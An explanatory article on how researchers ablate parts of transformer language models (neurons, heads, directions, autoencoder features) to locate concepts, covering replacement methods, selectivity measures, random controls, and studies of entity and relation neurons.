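# Locating concepts in language models by ablation, and whether fine categories fail before coarse ones

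## What does it mean to locate a concept by ablation?

Ablation is a way of finding out what the parts of a trained language model do. A researcher switches off one part, or overwrites what it computes, and then checks which abilities the model has lost. The method is based on lesion studies in neuroscience. If a patient with damage to one region of the brain can no longer do something, that region probably contributed to the lost ability. With a language model, a researcher can do exact damage, undo it, and repeat it thousands of times.

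People who use ablation often want to know where a model holds a concept, such as birds, Paris or the past tense. One question is whether ablation can locate a concept at all, in the sense of tying it to a small, identifiable set of parts. Another is whether, as the damage grows, a model loses fine distinctions, such as between canaries and robins, before broad ones, such as between animals and tools. People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, lose the fine distinctions first.

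### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 layers in Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and 26 in Google's Gemma 3-1B. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

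A layer does not replace the vector that reaches it. It adds to it. This running total is the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens to an information highway through the model. Each layer adds two things, the output of its attention heads and the output of its MLP, so that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, can write the whole step as a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step):

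*stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output*

After the last layer, the residual stream is the starting vector plus everything the components added. This makes ablation practical, because a researcher can remove one term from the sum and let the rest of the computation run. Later components then receive an altered stream, so the measured effect includes the changes in their outputs as well as the loss of the removed term.

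Attention heads move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel (32 in Llama 3.2-1B). A head computes how well the current token matches each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the stream. One well-studied type, the induction head, completes repeated sequences. After A B C A B, it uses the output of a head in an earlier layer to find what followed B the first time, and makes C more likely to come next.

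The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and converts the result back to a vector of the original length. Each number in the longer list is a neuron. Much of a model's retrieval of facts seems to happen in its MLPs, so their neurons are the obvious place to look for a concept.

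Individual neurons are often a poor place to look for a concept because many are polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Whether or not it is correct, researchers have turned to directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers, much as north-east is a single heading that combines two axes of a map. A vector can contain more or less of a given direction.

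Directions are unlabelled, and one tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations (the numbers it computes for a given text) as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. Each direction in the stock is called a feature. Features tend to match recognisable concepts better than neurons do, though some have no effect on what the model does. The unit of an ablation can be a layer, a head, a neuron, a direction or a feature.

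### What the experiments count as a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct, reusable piece of information that is recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Experiments measure this only indirectly, by testing a model on a set of questions about the concept and counting the model as having the concept if it answers them well.

The sets vary widely. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) removed features for such things as the capital, currency and language of China, or the past tense of "hide", and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), the concept is a single entity, such as Barack Obama, and the test is whether the model still recalls facts about that entity. The concept can also be grammatical. *Different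 types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) scored models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs with only one grammatical sentence in each pair.

The result of an ablation applies only to the kinds of questions tested. Suppose every bird question gives a description and asks for the bird's name. A low score after an ablation could mean that the model has lost its knowledge of birds, or that it has lost only its access to their names and might still complete a sentence about what sparrows build in spring.

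### Four things that "located here" can mean

The claim that a model holds the concept of birds in 200 particular neurons can mean any of four things: that these neurons respond to birds, that the model needs them to answer questions about birds, that they are enough to produce bird-related behaviour, or that the model uses them for nothing else. Each claim requires different evidence, and people easily confuse them.

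Response takes the least work to establish. A researcher records neuron activations while the model processes text and looks for activity that tracks the concept, often by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activations. This involves no ablation and does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) state in *Causal Abstraction* that successful probing does not guarantee a causal role.

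Ablation tests whether a model needs particular units to perform a task. Barez and colleagues score this need as the share of performance lost when the units are removed, so a fall from 80 correct answers to 20 gives 0.75. The score means little without a random control, an ablation of equally many units chosen by chance, because any damage lowers performance. In the experiments on grammar, ablating the 0.5% of units most closely linked to it had an average effect of 5.34%, against 0.97% for random units. Ablating the top 5% raised the effect to 15.17%, but ablating as many random units had an effect of 12.72%, so nearly all of the increase would have occurred whichever units were removed.

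Neurons can respond to a concept without being needed to detect it. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected neurons in BERT, an older Google model, that distinguished human text from the output of six text generators, and then overwrote them with their average values. For five of the six generators, this lowered the accuracy of a classifier using BERT's activations by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points. Overwriting random neurons lowered it by up to 0.06 points. The loss stood out only for the sixth generator, at 1.06 points. The study treats these figures as a lower bound because overwriting with averages can push a network into states it does not normally enter.

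More generally, a null result doesn't show that the ablated unit lacks the feature, because other units may carry it too. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), which studies an unusual model built around logical operations, found a unit that tracked the difference between function words and content words. Ablating it barely changed the model's predictions, by less than a thousandth of a nat (a unit of information). The paper's explanation is that many units carry the feature, so the model can do without any one of them. Removing the feature's direction removes it from all of those units at once, so the paper argues for ablating directions rather than single units.

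To test whether a set of units is sufficient for a behaviour, a researcher usually runs the model on a prompt without the concept, copies in the units' activations from a prompt that contains it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. Ablation can test the same claim by disabling everything except the chosen units. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* tested necessity and sufficiency separately. It first suppressed neurons to see whether the model forgot the matching entity and nothing else, which happened for 131 of 200, and then tested whether switching on one such neuron could steer the output. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, meaning a set of units and the connections between them, typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. Even when a direction can switch a model's refusals on and off, for example,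 the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

The remaining claim is that the units serve nothing else. Ablation can refute this if it impairs even one unrelated ability along with the bird concept, but it can't prove it, because nobody can test every other ability. An experiment can instead measure selectivity, which is how much more the ablation harms performance on the target questions than on the control questions. The result depends on which controls the researcher chose.

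Geiger and colleagues add a limit that applies even to a perfect ablation. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple, human-understandable account of a network is faithful to what the network computes. In this theory, an ablation study corresponds to an account with only three variables: an input, an output, and a switch for whether the concept has been removed. The model behaves normally when the switch is off and shows the expected deficit when it is on. The account has no variable for the values the concept can take, so it does not distinguish a canary from a robin. An ablation can therefore show that a model uses a concept, but not how the model uses it. To learn how, a researcher has to swap values, for instance by inserting the activations for "robin" while the model processes "canary" and checking that the answers become the right ones for robins.

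### Single and double dissociation

Control questions also support an older kind of inference, which neuropsychologists developed for patients. The scores below are invented.

| | Bird questions correct | Tool questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 90% |
| After ablation A | 40% | 88% |
| After ablation B | 87% | 45% |

Ablation A lowers the score on bird questions by 50 points and on tool questions by 2, a selectivity of 48 points. On its own, this is a single dissociation, meaning that one ability fails while another survives. It is not enough to show that the units in A are specific to birds, because the bird questions may simply be more fragile. If they are harder, or if the model learned their answers from fewer examples, damage almost anywhere might lower their score first. Ablation B has the opposite effect, sharply lowering the tool score while the bird score stays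 about the same. Together the two ablations form a double dissociation, which shows that neither set of questions is more fragile in general.

In the textbook human case, damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs its comprehension. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual, modest conclusion that the two areas have a "relative functional independence", and notes that critics have long disputed the underlying assumption of separate mental modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that networks without separable modules can produce the same crossed pattern of impairments.

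Real models seldom give results as clean as those in the invented table. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) identified neurons selective for Chinese and for English in 17 models, ablated each group, and compared the damage on 44 sentences per language. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons produced no reliable difference between the languages in 12 of them. The formal test for a crossed pattern, which adds the two selectivities together, was still positive in every model. The invented table would score 48 plus 42 on this test, but a model with 48 and zero would also pass, so a positive sum is weaker evidence than a double dissociation. The study concludes only that most models have some language-specific structure that can be localised, and that which language it favours, and how cleanly, depends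 on the method used to rank neurons.

### Graded specificity

Some concepts, such as birds and tools, are separate categories, while others are nested, as canaries are within birds and birds within animals. Graded specificity is the pattern in which increasing damage destroys knowledge of fine categories before coarse ones, and it can be seen in naming errors. Suppose we describe to a model a small yellow songbird that people keep in cages and ask what it is.

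- "Robin" is wrong, but close. The model has lost what sets canaries apart from other birds and has kept the fact that this is a bird.
- "Animal" is true and too general. The coarse category is still available and the fine one is not.
- "Hammer" crosses the line between living things and tools, so the coarse category has failed too.

Graded specificity predicts that as damage becomes more severe, through ablating a larger share of units or adding stronger noise, the model will replace "canary" with answers like "robin" and "animal", and will answer "hammer" only late or never. If "hammer" appears as early as "robin", the damage is affecting every level of category at once.

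The bird and tool scores have already shown a weakness in this pattern, which is that losing fine knowledge while keeping coarse knowledge is a single dissociation. Telling a canary from a robin takes more precision than telling an animal from a tool, so almost any system that loses precision will confuse the two birds first. An ablation that had the opposite result, sparing canary against robin but ruining animal against tool, would show that the two levels can fail independently. Without such a result, the order of failure is evidence about how a model organises its categories only to the extent that the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain it.

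## How are units chosen and ablated?

In an ablation experiment on any concept, a researcher picks candidate units, ablates them, and tests the model on questions about that concept and about other things. The researcher then ablates randomly chosen units for comparison, and repeats the procedure with fewer and more units.

### Choosing candidate units

The simplest way to pick candidates comes from brain imaging. To find the language areas of one person's brain, neuroscientists scan the person reading sentences and then reading strings of made-up words, and mark the places that respond more to the sentences. They call this a localizer. The same contrast works in a language model. For birds, a researcher runs the model on texts about birds and on similar texts about tools, and ranks the neurons by

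*contrast = average activation on bird texts − average activation on tool texts*

usually after dividing by how much the activation varies, so that a small but steady difference outranks a large erratic one. The raw difference favours outlier neurons, whose activations are huge on almost any text, which matters in the dispute over whether language models contain a language network. In any case, a contrast measures only response, so it can suggest what to ablate but can't replace the ablation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report that an earlier team used a localizer to find neurons that language tasks depend on, but had mixed results with reasoning.

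Han and colleagues themselves use attribution patching, which also takes into account whether a neuron affects the answer. It starts from two texts that differ in one detail and have different right answers. After "The keys on the table" the verb should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". Each neuron gets the score

*attribution = (activation on the original text − activation on the alternative text) × gradient*

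The gradient is the rate at which an output measure, here the model's preference for "are" over "is", changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8, which estimates how much the preference for "are" would fall if the activation were 1 instead of 3. A neuron with the same difference in activation but a gradient of zero has an attribution of zero.

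The main advantage of attribution patching is speed. It scores all the neurons from one run on each text and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. Measuring each replacement directly takes one run per neuron, and Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models in the study, has about 1.8 million neurons in its MLPs.

The scores are estimates, because they assume that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that when the gradient is close to zero at the original activation, the score is small however much the neuron matters. This can happen when the model gives its answer a probability so close to 1 that a slight change in the activation barely affects it, even though a full replacement would. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two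 texts. Another, relevance patching, treats the model's non-linear operations as linear during the backward pass.

The two remedies often give different results. When Li and Subramani scored the same heads and MLPs with both, the scores correlated only weakly, at 0.36 on average. They then built a circuit for each task from the top-scoring units, and measured overlap as the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when both were built with integrated gradients, so the scoring method changed the circuit more than the task did. With single neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, but circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped at all.

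Results also depend on which numbers a researcher scores. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons inside an MLP with the numbers in its output. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output numbers for the same performance, and about 200 neurons were almost enough for Llama 3.1 8B to match verbs to their subjects. The team hypothesizes that the MLP encourages information to line up with single neurons by applying its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which it doesn't do to the numbers in its output.

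The most direct method is to ablate units and measure the effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the basic version, in which a researcher removes one head at a time. This takes one evaluation per head, which was manageable for BERT's 144 heads. Testing groups of heads takes fewer evaluations. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) covered 1,152 heads with 200 trials, each of which ablated a random 5% of them. A regression then found the head scores that best explained the 200 changes in accuracy, assuming that the effects of ablated heads add up. The paper treats that assumption as a convenience for ranking heads, since heads do interact. For example, if a later head compensates for an ablated one, removing either alone may do little harm.

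### Removing a unit's contribution

Let *a(x)* be a unit's activation on a text *x*. Most ablations replace this value with another.

| Ablation | What replaces *a(x)* |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of *a(x′)* over a set of reference texts *x′* |
| Resample | *a(x′)* for one other text *x′*, drawn at random |
| Peak | the most common value of *a(x′)* over the reference texts |
| Counterfactual | *a(x\*)*, where *x\** is the same text with the relevant detail changed |

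The first four replacements carry no information about the text the model is reading, but the counterfactual one does, because *x\** shares most of its words with *x*. The counterfactual replacement removes only the information that differs between the two texts and substitutes information for the wrong answer.

When the unit is a direction, the researcher removes one component of a vector and leaves the rest alone. Let *h* be the vector in the residual stream and *w* the direction, scaled to a length of 1. The product *h·w* (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) measures how far *h* extends along *w*. Subtracting that much of *w* gives

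*h′ = h − (h·w)w*

With *h* = (2, 3) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), *h·w* is 3.6 and *h′* = *h − (h·w)w* is (−0.16, 0.12), which has no component along *w*. The vector *w* must have length 1, because doubling its length would make the formula subtract four times as much. This projection is a zero ablation along one direction. For a mean ablation, the researcher subtracts *(h·w − m)w* instead, where *m* is the average of *h·w* over the reference texts. A concept can occupy several directions, in which case a probe refitted after the projection still detects it. Iterative nullspace projection therefore repeats the removal with a new probe each time.

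A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a sum (leaving out a constant term):

*h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e*

Each *f* is the strength of a feature on this text, each *d* is that feature's direction, and *e* is the error, meaning whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. To ablate feature *k*, the researcher subtracts its term:

*h′ = h − fₖdₖ*

Unlike a projection, this removes only the amount that the autoencoder assigns to feature *k* and leaves the contributions of other features that point partly the same way. In their tests on Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani left *e* unchanged, so that inserting the autoencoders without ablating anything did not alter the model's output. Dropping *e* would have added the damage from losing it to every ablation. This error was 6% of the variance after the first layer and 53% at its worst. Because *e* is left unchanged, any bird information in it remains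 even after every bird feature is ablated.

A researcher can also edit the model's weights instead of overwriting activations. Zeroing the weights that carry a neuron's output to the residual stream has the same effect as zeroing its activation on every text, and zeroing a whole output matrix silences every neuron or head that feeds through it. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) trains a small adjustment to the weight matrices until the model no longer prefers right answers to wrong ones on a target task, with a penalty that discourages effects on ordinary text. This method doesn't require choosing units in advance, but training may reach its goal by any route, such as interfering with an ability that is still intact elsewhere. The edit's location is therefore weaker evidence of where the ability was.

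### Why zeroing removes more than information

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.1 on texts about birds and 4.9 on all other texts, and it feeds into the next layer with a weight of 2. The next layer normally receives 10.2 from this neuron on bird texts and 9.8 on others. Zero ablation changes both inputs to 0, a shift of about 10. Mean ablation changes both to 10.0, a shift of only 0.2, if the reference set contains equal numbers of bird texts and other texts.

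Both ablations remove everything the neuron conveys about birds, because the next layer now receives the same number on every text. Nearly all of the larger shift comes from removing a constant that was present whether or not the text mentioned a bird. If the model then fails on bird questions, the failure may have nothing to do with the neuron's information about birds.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on a particular text. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zero ablation is a reasonable test of whether the model can run without a unit at all, because the model may well rely on the average. For locating a concept, the deviation is what matters.

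Zeroing can also push the model off-distribution, into internal states that never occurred in training. The next layer was trained on inputs close to 10 from the bird neuron, so training did not determine how it should respond to 0. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the text, from spoofing, the harm caused by the replacement value itself. That value can make the model treat the text as a different one, or it can contradict the information from other units and leave later layers with an incoherent mixture.

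To estimate the share of each, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a unit's activation. Any constant deletes all of the unit's information about the text, so damage beyond this minimum must be spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a resampled value. On this task, spoofing therefore made up about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical unit and about two-thirds of the damage from replacing its activation with the mean.

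The mean is an imperfect replacement because it can be a value the neuron never takes. A neuron that outputs 0 on half of all texts and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. The result also depends on the reference texts. If only one in a hundred is about birds, the bird neuron's mean is 4.902, and mean ablation shifts the next layer by about 0.4 on bird texts and by almost nothing on the rest. The same neuron then looks far more selective than it did with a balanced reference set.

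Resampling always inserts a value that the unit takes on some text, but that value may be inconsistent with the rest of what the model has computed. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the numbers that Mistral 7B's attention heads compute. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero, but to between 18% and 27% with resampling, which took its values from random or machine-generated text. Zero did well here because most of these numbers are centred near zero. With 90% ablated in another model, RoBERTa, zero did slightly better than the mean and clearly better than the peak, so the least harmful method can depend on both the model and how much is ablated.

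### Measuring selectivity

There are two common ways to turn the drops in accuracy on target and non-target questions into a measure of selectivity:

*selectivity as a difference = target drop − non-target drop*

*selectivity as a ratio = target drop ÷ non-target drop*

The ratio is unreliable when the non-target drop is close to zero. An ablation that lowers the bird score by 2 points and the tool score by 0.1 has a ratio of 20, although it barely affects the model's knowledge of birds. One that lowers the bird score by 40 points and the tool score by 4 has a ratio of only 10. In a test of 200 questions, each answer is worth half a point, so one more wrong answer about tools can halve the ratio. If the ablation slightly improves the tool score, the ratio is negative and meaningless.

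Han and colleagues sorted 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and used attribution patching to pick the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. They then ablated one task's neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. Ablating language neurons lowered scores by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by 0.46 points on tasks in other domains, a ratio of 44.3. When they instead ablated the neurons of other domains and tested language, the average drop was 0.38 points. Using this figure in place of 0.46 raises the ratio to 53.9, although the two differ by only 0.08 points. Selectivity measured as a difference barely changes, from 19.9 to 20.0 points.

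Which domain is the most selective can depend on whether selectivity is measured as a ratio or a difference. Ablating the formal-reasoning neurons lowers performance by 32.0 points in their own domain and 3.0 points in the others. Their ratio of 10.6 is far below that of the language neurons, but their difference of 29.0 points is larger.

The difference between two accuracy drops can also mislead when one set of questions has more accuracy to lose than the other. In Li and Subramani's tests, Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on a true-or-false logic task, about what guessing would give, so no ablation could lower its score much. The usual remedy is to choose tasks on which the intact model does well and to express each drop as a share of the intact score. Reports should always give the two raw drops alongside any measure that combines them.

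Li and Subramani also use a measure that keeps the questions the same and changes the ablation. For each task, they take the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit and subtract the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. If bird questions are fragile, they fail after any of these ablations, so the subtraction largely cancels out the fragility. When integrated gradients selected the units, the difference averaged 0.7 points for circuits made of heads and whole MLPs and 29.4 points for circuits of neurons. Ablating the circuits of heads and MLPs seriously lowered accuracy on their own tasks, but so did ablating the circuits for unrelated tasks. The study chose its circuits from 1,000 examples of each task and measured accuracy on 200 others.

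### Random controls and severity

Li and Subramani build a random control into their measure of necessity:

*necessity = (accuracy after the random ablation − accuracy after the circuit ablation) ÷ intact accuracy*

If the intact model scores 90%, a random ablation leaves 80% and the circuit ablation leaves 35%, necessity is the 45-point gap between the two ablations divided by 90, or 0.5. The random control has as many units as the circuit and the same mix of heads and MLPs. The mix matters because MLPs make up only about 4% of the units in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. An unmatched draw would consist almost entirely of heads and lower the score less. A good match isn't always available. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and its circuits for single prompts contain 20 to 24 of them on average, which leaves very few for the control.

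A control also has to consist of units that could have had an effect. On any one text, nearly all features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Ablating a control drawn from all features would therefore do little, which would make the chosen features look important by comparison. Li and Subramani avoid this by drawing only from features that differed between the two versions of at least one example. When researchers ablate directions, the equivalent control is to project out the same number of random directions.

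Comparing against a single random set of units is seldom enough. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated random sets of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B and found an average drop of 6.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The standard deviation was 5.8 points, so a single random set could easily have shown no effect or twice the average. Ablating the five heads selected for GSM8K lowered the score by 40.6 points, well outside that range.

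The final step is to vary the severity of the ablation. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranked all the heads of each model by several criteria and ablated the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, until none were left. Five random orderings of the same heads served as the control at every step. A sweep like this protects against a lucky choice of cut-off and is essential for testing graded specificity.

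The severity of an ablation can change how selective it appears, and the effect depends on the measure. Han and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, ablating different shares of neurons. The last column shows differences calculated from their figures.

| Neurons ablated | Drop in the same domain (points) | Drop in other domains (points) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
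| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

Selectivity falls steadily as the ablation grows when measured as a ratio, but rises when measured as a difference. Both results are correct for the same data, because larger ablations do more damage to the target domain in absolute terms, but a growing share of the total damage falls outside it.

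### How often the ablation method changes the conclusion

Seven papers from 2025 and 2026 tested their results with more than one replacement value, and the main conclusion held in six of them. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation in place of zero. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons, and neuron circuits were still the only clearly task-specific ones. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating the five selected heads lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the mean, and lowered scores on general tasks by about 1 point either way. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first layer's MLP mattered most for factual recall in GPT-2 small whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another text.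 *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which chose heads for adapting models to less common languages, confirmed under zero ablation that the heads mattered, but got less consistent results when it kept only the chosen heads and zeroed all the others.

The two methods agree here, although they differed fifty-fold on the bird neuron. This is partly because many units are centred near zero, so their means are almost zero. The controls also help, because zeroing the bird neuron disturbs every text about equally, so the tool score should fall along with the bird score, keeping selectivity low. But the controls can't rule out that the bird questions are more sensitive to this general disturbance.

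The choice of ablation method affects the sizes and rankings of effects more than the main conclusions. When Han and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen2.5-32B, ablating each domain's neurons harmed that domain most under all three. But ablating language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 19.6 points with counterfactual ablation, 8.5 with zero ablation and 6.2 with mean ablation. The team expected the largest drop from counterfactual ablation because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The domain with the highest ratio also changed, from language under counterfactual and zero ablation to formal reasoning under mean ablation.

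*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that a weak selection method's results can depend heavily on the replacement value. The goal was to find the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the main heads for a task are removed. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.60 when the replacement value was zero and 0.75 when it was the mean, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's own ranking, which accounts for the heads already missing, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacement values tested.

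*Thinking Sparks!* is the exception among the seven. It studied attention heads that emerge when developers train a model to reason. Mean ablation of either a set of these reasoning heads or a set of heads from the base model lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The paper therefore switched to zero ablation, and it interprets the resulting drops only as evidence that the heads are necessary when tested by turning them off completely. That interpretation is careful, but choosing a method because another one failed to separate the groups makes a positive result more likely.

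The rate of one exception in seven is unreliable because most of these comparisons are authors' checks on their own findings, some cover a single model or a handful of heads, and a paper whose result disappeared under a second method might never have been published.

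## Can ablation remove one concept and spare the rest?

Ablation can stop a language model from correctly answering questions about one person or place while it still answers questions about others, but only for some concepts and in some models. Changing a single neuron is enough in the best case, while in the worst, zeroing 3,000 neurons chosen for a concept doesn't change the model's accuracy on it.

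### Knowledge neurons

Research on locating single concepts grew out of earlier work on single facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons behind a particular fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They scored neurons with integrated gradients and compared several paraphrases of the fact to exclude neurons tied to one wording. They then intervened on the remaining neurons to see whether the model's answer changed.

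Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, objected that knowledge neurons carry word patterns rather than facts. Paraphrases of a question still share its most important words, so a neuron that makes "Paris" more likely wherever "capital" and "France" occur together would pass the paraphrase test. Ablating it would lower the probability of the right answer, but it might play no part in any other question about Paris. A stricter test would vary both the question and the name used for the same thing.

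### Single neurons for single entities

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* does both and is the strongest case so far for localising single concepts. Its title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. The equivalent in a language model is an entity cell, an MLP neuron that responds to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it.

The team took 200 well-known people, places, organisations and other entities (mostly films) from PopQA, a set of factual questions. For each entity they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They rescaled the activations using each neuron's average and spread on 399 unrelated prompts, and then gave each neuron the score

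*stability = (average activation)² ÷ standard deviation across the entity's prompts*

A neuron with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 64, while one with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The highest-scoring neuron in the model becomes the candidate for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

The team tested each candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, on a scale anchored to its performance on unfamiliar names. Recall of facts about Trump fell only to 0.996. Across the whole set, 131 entities passed this kind of check and 69 had no reliable single neuron. Those without one include China, Italy, California, George Washington and Muhammad Ali, while Mali, Idaho and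 Turin passed. People had the lowest pass rate, with 26 of 48 passing, compared with 56 of 82 places.

A multiplier of −3 replaces a neuron's contribution with one three times as large in the opposite direction, so part of the harm may be spoofing rather than lost information. Recall for Trump stayed intact, which shows that the change does not damage the model in general. It does not show that simply removing the Obama neuron's contribution would have been enough.

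The choice of neurons is also noisy. The study used only two prompts per entity, so any neuron whose two activations happen to be almost equal gets a very large score. Some of the 69 failures may therefore come from picking the wrong neuron.

The team also tested whether switching on an entity's neuron was enough to recover answers about that entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and switched on one entity's neuron. The intact model, given the real name, had the right answer among its five most likely next tokens for 109 of 262 questions. On those 109, switching on the matching neuron recovered the answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the team switched on another entity's neuron or none. The team chose the best strength for each entity from nine settings between 1 and 200, which they acknowledge can make the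 result look better than a fixed strength would.

Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did versions of "Paris" in several scripts. This is evidence that the neurons don't only detect particular strings of letters. But Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. All four entities passed the check because the effect was specific compared with the control entities, even though suppressing a shared neuron must affect both members of the pair.

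The evidence is much weaker for models other than Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, which kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. The last column of the table counts the entities for which switching on up to five neurons restored enough of the right answer's probability.

| Model | Entities passing the ablation check (of 200) | Of these, entities recovered by switching neurons on |
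|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In each of the last four models, at least 160 of the 200 entities had no reliable single neuron. In OLMo-7B, which had the best recovery rate of the four, suppressing the target's neuron also lowered recall for the control entity.

Even a successful ablation may locate what the model uses to access knowledge rather than where it stores that knowledge. The study's own interpretation is that an early neuron identifies the entity and later, more distributed parts of the model retrieve the facts. If so, suppressing the Obama neuron would stop the model from retrieving facts about Obama without erasing them.

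### Thousands of neurons for a relation or a concept

A fact links an entity to something else through a relation, such as "is the chief executive of". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that serve a relation whichever entity it involves. They studied 12 relations in Llama-2 7B and 13B, and ranked neurons by how well their output separated prompts about one relation from prompts about the others. They then zeroed the top 3,000, which is about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the smaller model and 0.2% in the larger. (They count numbers at three points in each MLP as neurons, including its output.)

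The test used 50 new facts per relation, with different entities from those used to choose the neurons. Zeroing the chosen neurons clearly lowered accuracy for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons, averaged over ten draws, made little difference. But accuracy fell to zero in only one case, the country of a landmark in the 13B model.

Relations also differed greatly in how sensitive they were to ablation. In the 7B model, zeroing just 50 neurons cut accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 neurons were zeroed. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers may depend on fewer neurons.

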